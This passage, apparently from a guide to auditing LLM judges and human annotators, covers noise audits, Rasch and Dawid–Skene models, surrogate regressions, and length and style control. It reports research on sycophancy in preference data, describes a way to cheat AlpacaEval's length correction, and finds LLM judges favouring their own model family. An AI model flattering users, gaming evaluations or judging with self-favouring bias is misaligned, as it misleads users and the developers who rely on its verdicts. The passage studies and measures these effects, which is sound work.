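Other reliability ratios have the same weakness. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test whether a judge stays stable when its instructions gain typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. One of their measures divides the variance in estimated quality by that variance plus the measurement error, and they take a result below 0.7 as a sign that the model cannot serve as a judge. If the error variance is 0.3, a sample with a quality variance of 1 gives 1 / 1.3, or 0.77, while a sample with a quality variance of 0.4 gives 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57. The judge therefore passes on the first sample and fails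 on the second, even though its error is the same. Zhu objects to the threshold for this reason.

Judges are also less consistent on harder items. For the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on both benchmarks, the median flip rate was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on the harder JudgeBench, where the pairs have objectively right answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 0.13 to 0.38. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench, so one can't assume that difficulty raises every judge's flip rate by the same amount.

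The main sample should therefore be drawn at random from the pool that the labels will cover. An extra set of close calls is useful if the auditor reports it separately. Where right answers exist, error rates in each direction describe the judge better than a reliability ratio does. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist items missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a developer can see how lenient it is.

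### Separating the sources of disagreement

Psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised a simple exercise called a noise audit. An organisation gives the same cases to many of its professionals, who judge them independently, and measures how far their answers differ. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that 48 underwriters took part in an audit at an insurance company. *How noisy is your company*, published by strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%.

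Each percentage is the gap between two people's figures as a share of their average, so if one underwriter quoted $1,000, a typical colleague might have quoted about $1,760. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts valued the same company from the same accounts and differed by 44% on average. He and Kahneman warn that discussing a case before everyone has written down an answer hides this variation, because people move towards the view of whoever speaks first.

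A noise audit needs no right answers, and for the same reason it cannot find an error that everyone shares. It does show how large the disagreement is, and the next step is to find out where it comes from. Sibony distinguishes evaluators who are more generous overall, evaluators whose mood varies from day to day, and personal reactions to particular cases. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the size of each. It works best when every evaluator scores every item more than once, which is affordable with LLM judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 judges each scored 977 Brazilian school-leaving practice essays three times. The variation in their scores divided up like this:

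| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 60% |
| Overall severity of the judge | 17% |
| A judge's particular response to an essay or topic | 15% |
| Differences between repeated calls | 8% |

These shares let an auditor predict how much extra verdicts would help. If a developer used one call to one randomly chosen judge, 60% of the variance in scores would come from the essays. Averaging five calls to the same judge would shrink only the variance in the last row, raising the figure to 64%. Averaging one call to each of five judges would shrink the variance in the last three rows, raising it to 88%. But the essay row includes the effect of anything about an essay that sways all the judges alike, such as its length, so even 88% would not mean that the scores were valid.

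The audit also found that consistent judges were not always accurate. Nine of the judges reached the usual reliability standard of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Two trained people marked each of four sets of English essays. The best judge's error was smaller than the difference between the two people's marks on only one set, and between a third and nearly nine-tenths larger on the other three.

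When evaluators have scored different items, simple averages confuse harsh evaluators with weak items. The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by estimating both together. In the notation of Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, the chance that evaluator $r$ gives item $i$ a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$ on criterion $d$ follows

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

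The terms are the item's quality $\theta_i$, the evaluator's severity $\rho_r$, the difficulty $\delta_d$ of scoring well on the criterion, and the difficulty $\tau_c$ of the step from $c$ to $c+1$. A one-unit increase in the evaluator's severity multiplies the odds of a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$ by about 0.37 for every item.

Large gaps between an evaluator's verdicts and the fitted model's predictions show which cases the evaluator finds hard. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by people and by 17 small LLMs. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the cases they found hard to rate correlated at only 0.15. Judging whether a summary matched the article's facts was hard for the LLMs in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging coherence was hard for the LLMs in 35% of cases and for people in 57%. A developer with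 limited time from human raters could use it to check factual consistency.

The Rasch model assumes that a judge is equally severe on good and bad items. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that on two of its four English essay sets, compared with a human marker, all the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. For essays like these, adding a constant to a harsh judge's scores won't fully correct them.

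When evaluators assign categories rather than scores, the usual choice is the model Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates both the true category of each item and each evaluator's error rates. It starts with the majority verdict, estimates how often each evaluator departs from it, gives the better evaluators more weight, and repeats this until the estimates settle. Suppose it estimates that two annotators are right 60% of the time and a third is right 90% of the time. If the first two choose A, the third chooses B and both answers are equally common, the odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, so the model gives A a probability of 20%, even though the majority chose it.

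The model assumes that evaluators err independently once the true category is fixed. The two teachers always choose the longer essay, and the careful marker agrees with them on 58% of pairs, so the model would treat the longer essay as the right answer and estimate the careful marker's accuracy at 58%. A few items with known answers would expose the mistake.

| Method | What it separates | When to choose it |
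|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement and chance matches | Two evaluators, unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement and chance matches | Several evaluators, numerical scales or missing verdicts |
| Generalizability theory | Items, severity, particular responses and repeats | Everyone scores everything, and the question is how many judges or repeats to pay for |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Item quality, severity, criteria and steps on the scale | Scores from evaluators who saw different but overlapping items |
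| Dawid–Skene | True categories and each evaluator's errors | Categories, many evaluators and few or no right answers |

### How repeats limit a surrogate

Repeat agreement puts a ceiling on how well any surrogate can predict single verdicts. Suppose an evaluator has a usual answer to each pair and gives it with probability $p$ each time. Two verdicts on the same pair match if both are the usual answer or both are the other one:

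$$\text{repeat agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If repeat agreement is 0.82, then $p$, the probability that the evaluator gives its usual answer, is 0.9, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A surrogate that predicted the usual answer to every pair would still miss the other 10% of verdicts. A surrogate that predicts 84% of this evaluator's verdicts is therefore much closer to a full description than the figure suggests, because the ceiling is 90%. This ceiling applies only to single verdicts, and a surrogate could in principle match the usual answers every time.

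The calculation assumes that there are two options, that the annotator's usual answer stays the same between showings, and that departures from it are independent. An annotator who remembers the first verdict and repeats it will make the ceiling look too high. The calculation also assumes that the surrogate is given only the item. A surrogate that is also given the order of the responses or the previous verdict might predict some of the apparent noise.

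The formula also assumes that $p$ is the same for every pair, which is rarely true. Suppose the evaluator is certain about 64% of pairs and tosses a coin on the other 36%. Repeat agreement is again 0.82 (0.64 plus half of 0.36), but the best possible surrogate is right only 82% of the time. When $p$ varies, the ceiling lies somewhere between the repeat agreement and the formula's figure, so 90% is the most generous estimate. Sampling error widens the range. With 200 repeated pairs, an observed repeat agreement of 0.82 is compatible with formula values from about 0.87 to 0.93.

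LLM judges at temperature 0 often repeat their verdicts almost perfectly, which puts the ceiling on a surrogate's accuracy close to 100%. If a surrogate of such a judge predicts only 75% of verdicts, nearly all of the shortfall comes from cues the surrogate lacks or a rule it cannot express.

The same arithmetic explains how an LLM can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, as four of the judges in Han and colleagues' study did. If two annotators each independently give the typical human answer 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs, while a judge that always gives the typical answer agrees with each of them on 90%. The alternative annotator test also uses comparisons like this to decide whether an LLM may replace a human annotator, but they cannot show that the typical human answer is right.

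### Habits that ignore the item

Position bias is the easiest habit to measure. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the first position's share of wins on MT-Bench was within half a percentage point of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 was 8 points away from 50% and DeepSeek V3.2 was 9, so newer models were not always better. Showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only when both verdicts agree removes most of the effect, but it requires twice as many judgments.

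The same audit found almost no verbosity bias (a preference for longer responses). The researchers had switched off reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering, so the result may not hold for those judges as developers usually run them. The measure is also a raw correlation between length and verdict that doesn't adjust for quality. If the shorter responses in a benchmark tended to be better, a judge that favored longer responses could still score near zero.

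Severity, a general tendency to mark high or low, was the largest effect in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Out of 1,000 points, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a gap of 219 points. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and their reliability is unknown, but the gap between the two models doesn't depend on them. On the English essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the LLM judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

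Severity does the most damage when a score has to reach a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays in the set when the human scores would have passed them. Adding a constant to its scores, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut this share to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed when the human scores would have failed them. Estimating the constant from just ten essays still gave most of the available improvement in average error.

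A grader's severity cancels out in a preference pair if the same grader judges both responses. But if a developer builds pairs from separate scores by different graders, the response that went to the more lenient grader tends to win, and the reward model learns from a difference between graders as if it were a difference between responses.

An LLM judge's severity can also change when a newer model replaces an older one. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the scores in every pair differed by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. The other changes were 71, 45 and 19 points. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' writing would have appeared to get much worse. Re-scoring 20 anchor essays would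 have detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change that reliably would have required about 100. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of the change may come from the platform's software.

Halo is the tendency for one overall impression to colour every sub-score. For example, a marker who likes an essay's argument may also mark its grammar generously. Sub-scores also rise and fall together because good writers tend to be good at several things, so the audit measured the correlation that remained after the Rasch model had accounted for each essay's overall quality. The audit did not settle whether LLM judges show more halo than trained people. Its planned comparison suggested that they do, but the judges and the people had marked different essays on different criteria. When the judges scored the same traits on the same English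 essays as the people, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

A verdict can also depend on the previous one. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied this in three professions where the order of cases was close to random or they could control for the merits of each case. US asylum judges, in data covering 150,357 cases according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46*, were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike after calling the previous one a strike, even for pitches in exactly the same place. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike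 zone.

The third group was 188 Indian loan officers who reviewed old applications in an experiment, so the researchers knew which loans had turned out well. Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* reports that officers who earned a small payment for every approval were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving the one before. The effect was weaker when their pay depended on being right. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar cases is unlikely and must soon end. They cannot rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks worse after a good one.

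The test itself is a small surrogate model with the previous verdict as a cue. In the 2014 draft of the same work, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, write it as

$$Y_{t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and a negative $\beta_1$ means that the evaluator tends to alternate. If $a$ is the share of verdicts that are approvals, the habit reverses about $2|\beta_1|a(1-a)$ of the verdicts. With $\beta_1$ at −0.08 and half of the cases approved, it reverses about 4% of them.

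Because evaluators differ in how often they approve, pooling lenient and strict ones makes consecutive verdicts look alike and hides alternation. Subtracting each evaluator's average creates false alternation, because within a fixed average every approval leaves fewer for the other cases. An auditor who has randomised the order of items can avoid both problems by shuffling each evaluator's verdicts many times and checking whether the real sequence alternates more than the shuffled ones. The same test applies to an LLM judge that scores a batch of items in a single prompt, but isn't needed when each item is sent in a separate call, because no previous verdict can then influence the judge.

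## Fitting a simple model to the verdicts from listed cues

Once an auditor knows how far an evaluator's verdicts repeat, the next job is to find out which cues predict them. For preference pairs, the logistic regression takes this form:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A chosen})}{P(\text{B chosen})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\,(x_{A,j}-x_{B,j})$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is 0 when both responses are equally likely to win. Here $x_{A,j}$ is response A's value on cue $j$, such as its word count, and $\beta_j$ is the weight on that cue. If the evaluator always sees A first, $\beta_0$ includes any preference for the first position.

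### The procedure

1. List the cues before looking at any verdicts. An auditor who tries 40 irrelevant cues will find about two that pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. The list should include correctness, or whatever else the label should record, if someone has established it for these items. (Leaving it out on purpose gives a construct-blind predictor, which has a different use.)
2. Measure each cue on both responses and subtract. For some cues a relative difference works better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind the public ranking site Chatbot Arena, divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) then differ by 0.02, and responses of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33.
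3. Standardise, which means dividing each difference by its standard deviation, so that the weights are comparable. A few enormous responses can still dominate the fit. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, an analysis of votes on the French government's chatbot comparison site Compar:IA, deal with this in their larger models by capping differences at the 1st and 99th percentiles.
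4. Fit the regression with a penalty on large weights, usually $\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$. This is regularisation. It keeps the weights from swinging wildly when cues overlap or verdicts are few, but it also pulls every weight towards zero. The auditor chooses $\lambda$ by trying several values within the training data.
5. Hold out whole prompts. The auditor divides the prompts into, say, five groups, fits on four, predicts the fifth, and rotates. Everything that belongs to a prompt stays together, including repeats and swapped orders.
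6. Shuffle the verdicts at random and run the whole procedure again, a few hundred times if possible. Accuracy should drop to the level of guessing. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran this control on a different simple model, which predicted human labels from the internal activity of LLM judges. It was right 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of surface features, and 50.7% with shuffled labels.
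7. Report the accuracy on held-out prompts and each weight with an interval. Refitting on many random resamples of the prompts gives the intervals.

The surrogate's accuracy should be reported with a baseline. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose response B in 61.2% of pairs, so a surrogate that always answered "B" would be right that often. The paper reports the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. This is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher probability of A to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won. A constant answer always scores 0.5.

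### An invented grader

Suppose the procedure gives this formula for a grader:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = 0.9\cdot\text{length} + 0.5\cdot\text{lists} + 0.4\cdot\text{correctness}$$

Length is the standardised difference in length between A and B. Lists is +1 if only A has lists, −1 if only B has them and 0 otherwise, and correctness is coded the same way. The coefficients are 0.9 for length, 0.5 for lists and 0.4 for correctness. Suppose A is one unit longer, only A has lists, and only B is correct. The log-odds that A wins are 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.0, and $1/(1+e^{-1.0})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the wrong answer wins about 73% of the time.

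If A had been the right answer, the log-odds would have been 1.8 and A would have won 86% of the time. Being right therefore raises A's win rate by only 13 percentage points in this pair. When both responses have the same length and neither has lists, the right one wins 60% of the time, and just 0.44 units of extra length (0.4 / 0.9) would raise the wrong one's win rate to 50%.

Even a surrogate with exactly these weights would not predict most of the grader's choices with confidence. If the three differences are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of about 1, the surrogate would be right about 69% of the time, because in many pairs the grader is almost equally likely to choose either option. The grader would agree with its own earlier verdict on only about 60% of pairs. So 69% is about the highest accuracy a surrogate could reach for this grader.

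### Scores, trees and curves

For scores such as 1 to 5, the counterpart is an ordered logistic regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute to auditing AI graders, write it as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}\le k)}{P(\text{score}>k)} = c_k - \phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the weighted sum of the item's cues and $c_k$ is the cutpoint between scores $k$ and $k+1$. If the cutpoint between 3 and 4 is 0.5, an item with $\phi=0$ has a 62% chance of a 3 or lower, and an item with $\phi=1$ has a 38% chance. Unlike ordinary linear regression, the fit estimates the cutpoints from the data, so the step from 1 to 2 doesn't have to be as big as the step from 4 to 5.

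Dubois, Coppock and colleagues recommend comparing each fit with a null model that lacks the cue being tested, then checking the interval around the cue's weight. With enough data, even a trivial weight will pass a significance test, so they also suggest setting a band within which an effect is too small to matter. For logistic models, a common choice is −0.18 to 0.18. An auditor can rule out meaningful reliance on a cue only if the whole interval lies inside the band.

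A small decision tree does better than a weighted sum when the evaluator follows a rule with conditions. Suppose a grader picks the longer answer when the question is open-ended and the shorter one when it is factual. A tree that splits first on question type and then on length reproduces this rule exactly, but no weighted sum of the two cues can, because the effect of length reverses. An additive model, which replaces each $\beta_j x_j$ with a curve, is useful when each cue acts separately but nonlinearly. The effect of length is often nonlinear. On Compar:IA, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and only 6.3% among longer ones.

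Decision trees can change shape when a few verdicts change, so they are worth using only if they predict held-out verdicts better than a weighted sum does. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether their five formatting cues interacted by adding all ten pairwise products to the model. None of the ten was significant after correction for multiple tests, and accuracy didn't improve, so they kept the plain weighted sum.

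### How many verdicts, and when to pool evaluators

When most pairs are fairly close calls, a rough formula for the standard error of a weight on a standardised cue is

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{n\,(1-R^2)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of verdicts and $R^2$ is the share of the cue's variance that the other cues predict. With 400 verdicts and a cue unrelated to the rest, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.2. An audit with a four-in-five chance of detecting a weight of 0.4 needs about 200 verdicts, and for a weight of 0.2 it needs about 800. If the other cues predict three quarters of the cue's variance, both numbers quadruple. Several pairs from one prompt also carry less information than the same number from different prompts.

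Clearing an evaluator takes at least about 475 verdicts, because with fewer, the interval around the estimated weight extends beyond the ±0.18 band even if the estimate is exactly zero.

In Compar:IA, overlap widens the interval. With 127,092 votes, the formula gives an interval of ±0.011 for an unrelated cue. Zilinskas and colleagues fit a model with bold text, twelve other cues and a term for each of 116 AI models, and the interval they report for bold text works out to about twice as wide.

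Few annotators label 800 pairs each, so auditors often have to pool verdicts across annotators. A hierarchical model, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues use to compare several graders, gives each evaluator their own weight but pulls it towards the group's average, more strongly when that evaluator has supplied few verdicts. Suppose the group's average weight on length is 0.3 and evaluators typically differ from it by 0.2. One annotator's weight, estimated from their 100 verdicts alone, is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. Because the standard error equals the typical difference between evaluators and the average, the model adjusts the weight to 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8. If the estimate of 0.8 came from 1,600 verdicts, the adjusted weight would be about 0.77.

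A single fit to all the annotators' verdicts is reasonable when each annotator's weights, fitted separately, differ by no more than their standard errors would produce. It is also the right fit for predicting what a reward model would learn from the whole label set, since the reward model will also be trained on all the annotators together.

### Sharma's regression on human preferences

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of this method on human labels. It examined whether the labels used in training encouraged sycophancy, which is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

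The researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public set of human labels from the AI company Anthropic. Claude 2 suggested features, and the researchers grouped similar ones to reach a final list of 23, including how truthful, concise, empathetic and authoritative a response was, and whether it matched the user's beliefs. GPT-4 then compared the two responses in each pair on every feature, scoring each comparison −1, 0 or +1. A Bayesian logistic regression, whose prior acts as the penalty on large weights, predicted the human choice from these scores.

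The regression was right on 71.3% of 1,000 held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). The difference is well within the margin of error, which is nearly three points for 1,000 pairs. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects, and truthfulness also helped.

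Sharma and colleagues then refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also tried leaving out features. Matching the user's beliefs remained one of the most predictive features throughout, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. These are good checks, but the features did not include raw length. If annotators simply liked longer responses, that preference could only show up in the weights of features such as "informative" or "rigorous". GPT-4 also supplied the feature values, so any bias in its comparisons affects the weights. The researchers checked its labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2.

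Later work has narrowed the finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) applied a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid to hh-rlhf and two other label sets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between sets. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A single weight on agreement cannot distinguish annotators who rightly reward agreement with correct users from those who reward flattery.

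### Length control and style control

The next two methods use the same regression to correct a ranking rather than to describe an evaluator. In AlpacaEval, a test of chat models, an LLM judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its win rates were easy to inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

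Their regression has three terms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{model wins})}{P(\text{baseline wins})} = (\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_m\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{SD}}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the general strength of model $m$ against baseline $b$. The second is the effect of the difference in length, which the tanh function flattens so that increasing an already large difference adds little. The third accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero after fitting and recomputing the win rate gives an estimate of what the judge would have chosen if the two responses had been equally long.

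The correction narrowed the gap between the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model, which then scored 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but with so few models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The researchers also found a way to cheat the regression. They cut nearly all of a model's responses down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the model's predicted win rate at equal length rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the length weight reduced that to 12.2%. In an audit, a surrogate can likewise be badly wrong about comparisons that are rare in the data.

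Chatbot Arena introduced its own correction, style control, later in 2024. Visitors to the site see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMSYS already ranked the models with a logistic regression that had one strength term per model. Style control added four cues to that regression: response length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other three exceeded 0.031. After this correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena, as the site is now called, warned that a positive tone may simply be correlated with better answers.

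Both methods remain in use. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to correct for each bias. But in August 2025 it had gone back to an uncorrected ranking for search-based answers, because style affected votes on them differently. Compar:IA applies style control by default. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

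It's less clear that the corrected rankings are better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting, and 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. The first drop was well within chance. They recommend publishing both the raw and corrected rankings, which is sensible because we can't tell from votes alone whether a correction has removed a bias or a real difference in quality.

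### How the weights mislead

When cues are correlated, the weight a regression gives one cue depends on which others are included. Long responses usually have more lists and headers, so a regression can attribute much the same votes to length, lists or headers. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the weight on bold from 0.019 to 0.056. On Compar:IA, headers went with 22.3% higher odds of winning when they were the only formatting cue in the regression and 9.1% higher odds when the other four were included. Raw win rates are no more reliable. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), where LLMs chose between items such as names and numbers, the regression's weights were sometimes larger than the raw preferences and sometimes smaller.

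An auditor can detect weight shifting between overlapping cues by dropping cues one at a time and by checking whether two weights move in opposite directions across resamples. If they do, it is better to report their combined effect, as Sharma and colleagues did for two versions of "matches the user's beliefs", one covering stated beliefs and the other implied beliefs. Some cues overlap too little for this to matter. On Compar:IA, vocabulary variety (the share of different words in a moving window of 50) was nearly unrelated to response length, so little weight could shift between them.

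Omitted cues pass their effect to whatever is left. If cue 2 is missing, the weight on cue 1 becomes roughly

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is how much cue 2 typically rises when cue 1 rises by one unit. Suppose length and lists in the invented example correlate at 0.6, with both standardised. Dropping lists raises the weight on length from 0.9 to nearly 1.2. The more serious case is a grader who ignores length completely and gives correctness a weight of 1.5. If longer answers are more often right, with a correlation of 0.5, a surrogate without correctness will show a length weight above 0.5.

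Omitting a cue can distort the weights on the others. In Compar:IA votes, longer sentences went with 23.7% higher odds of winning, but only 2.3% higher once the fit accounted for which language model wrote each response. Voters had mostly preferred certain models, which happened to write long sentences. An auditor can test for omissions by adding plausible cues and seeing which weights change, but this works only for cues that someone has thought of.

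Length can also be a proxy for detail, since a longer answer may cover more of the question. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem where the explanation makes a response both longer and better. On Compar:IA, extra length helped short answers far more than long ones. This could be because short answers often left something out, or because voters like length up to a point. Adding a measure of completeness to the model helps to separate these explanations. If the weight on length then falls sharply, the evaluator was probably responding to content, provided that whoever scored completeness was not also swayed by length.

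Fitting one model to several annotators' verdicts can hide opposite habits. Suppose one annotator has a length weight of 0.8 and another has −0.8. When the responses differ in length by one unit, the first annotator picks the longer one 69% of the time and the second picks it 31% of the time, but a joint fit gives length a weight of zero. A pooled model that predicts no better than guessing, while separate models predict well, is a warning sign of this problem. Zilinskas and colleagues could not test for it because their data do not identify voters, but they found opposite effects across types of task. Code blocks had almost no effect overall (0.8% higher odds of winning), but the odds were 13.1% higher for coding requests and 6.1% lower for writing requests. They sorted prompts into tasks crudely, so the exact figures are tentative.

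A grader's length preference can go in either direction. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), an LLM judge slightly preferred shorter answers once the researchers held the student's profile and the tutors' personas fixed. The length weights ranged from −0.161 to −0.090, all within the ±0.18 band.

Leakage makes a surrogate look more accurate than it is. If the training data contain a pair in one order and the test data contain it in the other, a flexible model such as a deep tree can memorize the winner instead of predicting it. Leakage shows up as higher accuracy when rows are split at random than when whole prompts are held out. The shuffled-label control can also detect it, but only if all copies of a pair keep the same shuffled verdict. Shuffling each row separately gives the copies unrelated verdicts, so the control no longer reveals the leakage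 that still inflates the real result.

### Adding controls in stages

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked whether LLM judges favour responses from their own model family. They fitted nested regressions, each keeping the previous cues and adding more. The judges and responses came from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge scored its own responses. Each family judged every pairing of families on 194 prompts, with the two responses shown in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

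One judge's verdicts are not enough to show whether it is biased toward its own model family. A Qwen judge that prefers Qwen's responses may be biased, or Qwen's responses may be better. A measure that compares the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others correlated 0.95 with response quality across the four families. By that measure, Qwen, which had the strongest responses, looked strongly biased (+0.160), and Yi, which had the weakest, looked unbiased (−0.004).

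Awuni and colleagues instead held the responses fixed and compared judges. Qwen's responses won 62.0% of the support available from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Each family's share was therefore 7.6 percentage points higher with its own judge. The average difference across all four families was 6.7 points.

The nested regressions tested whether something else explained the judges' preference for responses from their own family. The first had a single cue, whether judge and response came from the same family, with a weight of 0.270. Later ones added the estimated quality of each family's responses, similarity of style, length, and terms for the judge, the family being judged, its opponent and the type of prompt. With all of these included, the weight was 0.301; it would have fallen if quality or length had explained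 the preference. The data set contained each judgement twice, once for each response, so the researchers calculated standard errors by prompt instead of treating the rows as independent.

That control is somewhat circular because the quality estimates came from the same judges. The researchers therefore added human labels for the 248 pairs where two annotators agreed and all four judges had verdicts. On those pairs, the family weight went from 0.370 to 0.382. The annotators' kappa was only 0.48, so the control could still have missed smaller differences in quality. The lift was positive in all 72 reasonable variations of the analysis that the researchers tried, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

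Position bias probably diluted it. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and the analysis counted those pairs as ties. For Gemma, the winner changed in 78.8% of pairs. Random inconsistency alone cannot explain that rate, because a judge choosing at random would change its verdict on only 50% of pairs.

One control did shrink the family weight, from 0.299 to 0.116. It measured how familiar each response was to the judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each word fragment in the response's opening. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per fragment to text from their own family as to text from other families. The drop does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because adding a cue to a logistic regression can change the other weights even if it is unrelated to the other cues. In the invented grader, for example, dropping lists and correctness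 would lower the length weight from 0.9 to about 0.84 even if neither were related to length. Judges may also prefer their own family's text because it is familiar. In that case, 0.299 is the total effect of the judge's family, and 0.116 is what remains between responses the judge finds equally familiar.

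## Finding cues that nobody listed

When a surrogate predicts few of a reliable evaluator's verdicts, the evaluator may be using a cue that isn't on the surrogate's list, and an auditor needs a way to find it without guessing.

A more flexible model can show that the surrogate is missing something. The auditor trains a neural network on the whole text to predict the same verdicts. If the network beats the surrogate by a wide margin on held-out prompts, the text contains information about the verdicts that the surrogate doesn't use. But nobody can tell what that information is by looking at the network's millions of parameters, so the auditor still has to identify it.

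Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial, using only the defendant's mug shot. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant poses, but the photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in who went to jail, depending on the measure. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of the network's predictions, compared with only 4.8 points between violent and non-violent charges.

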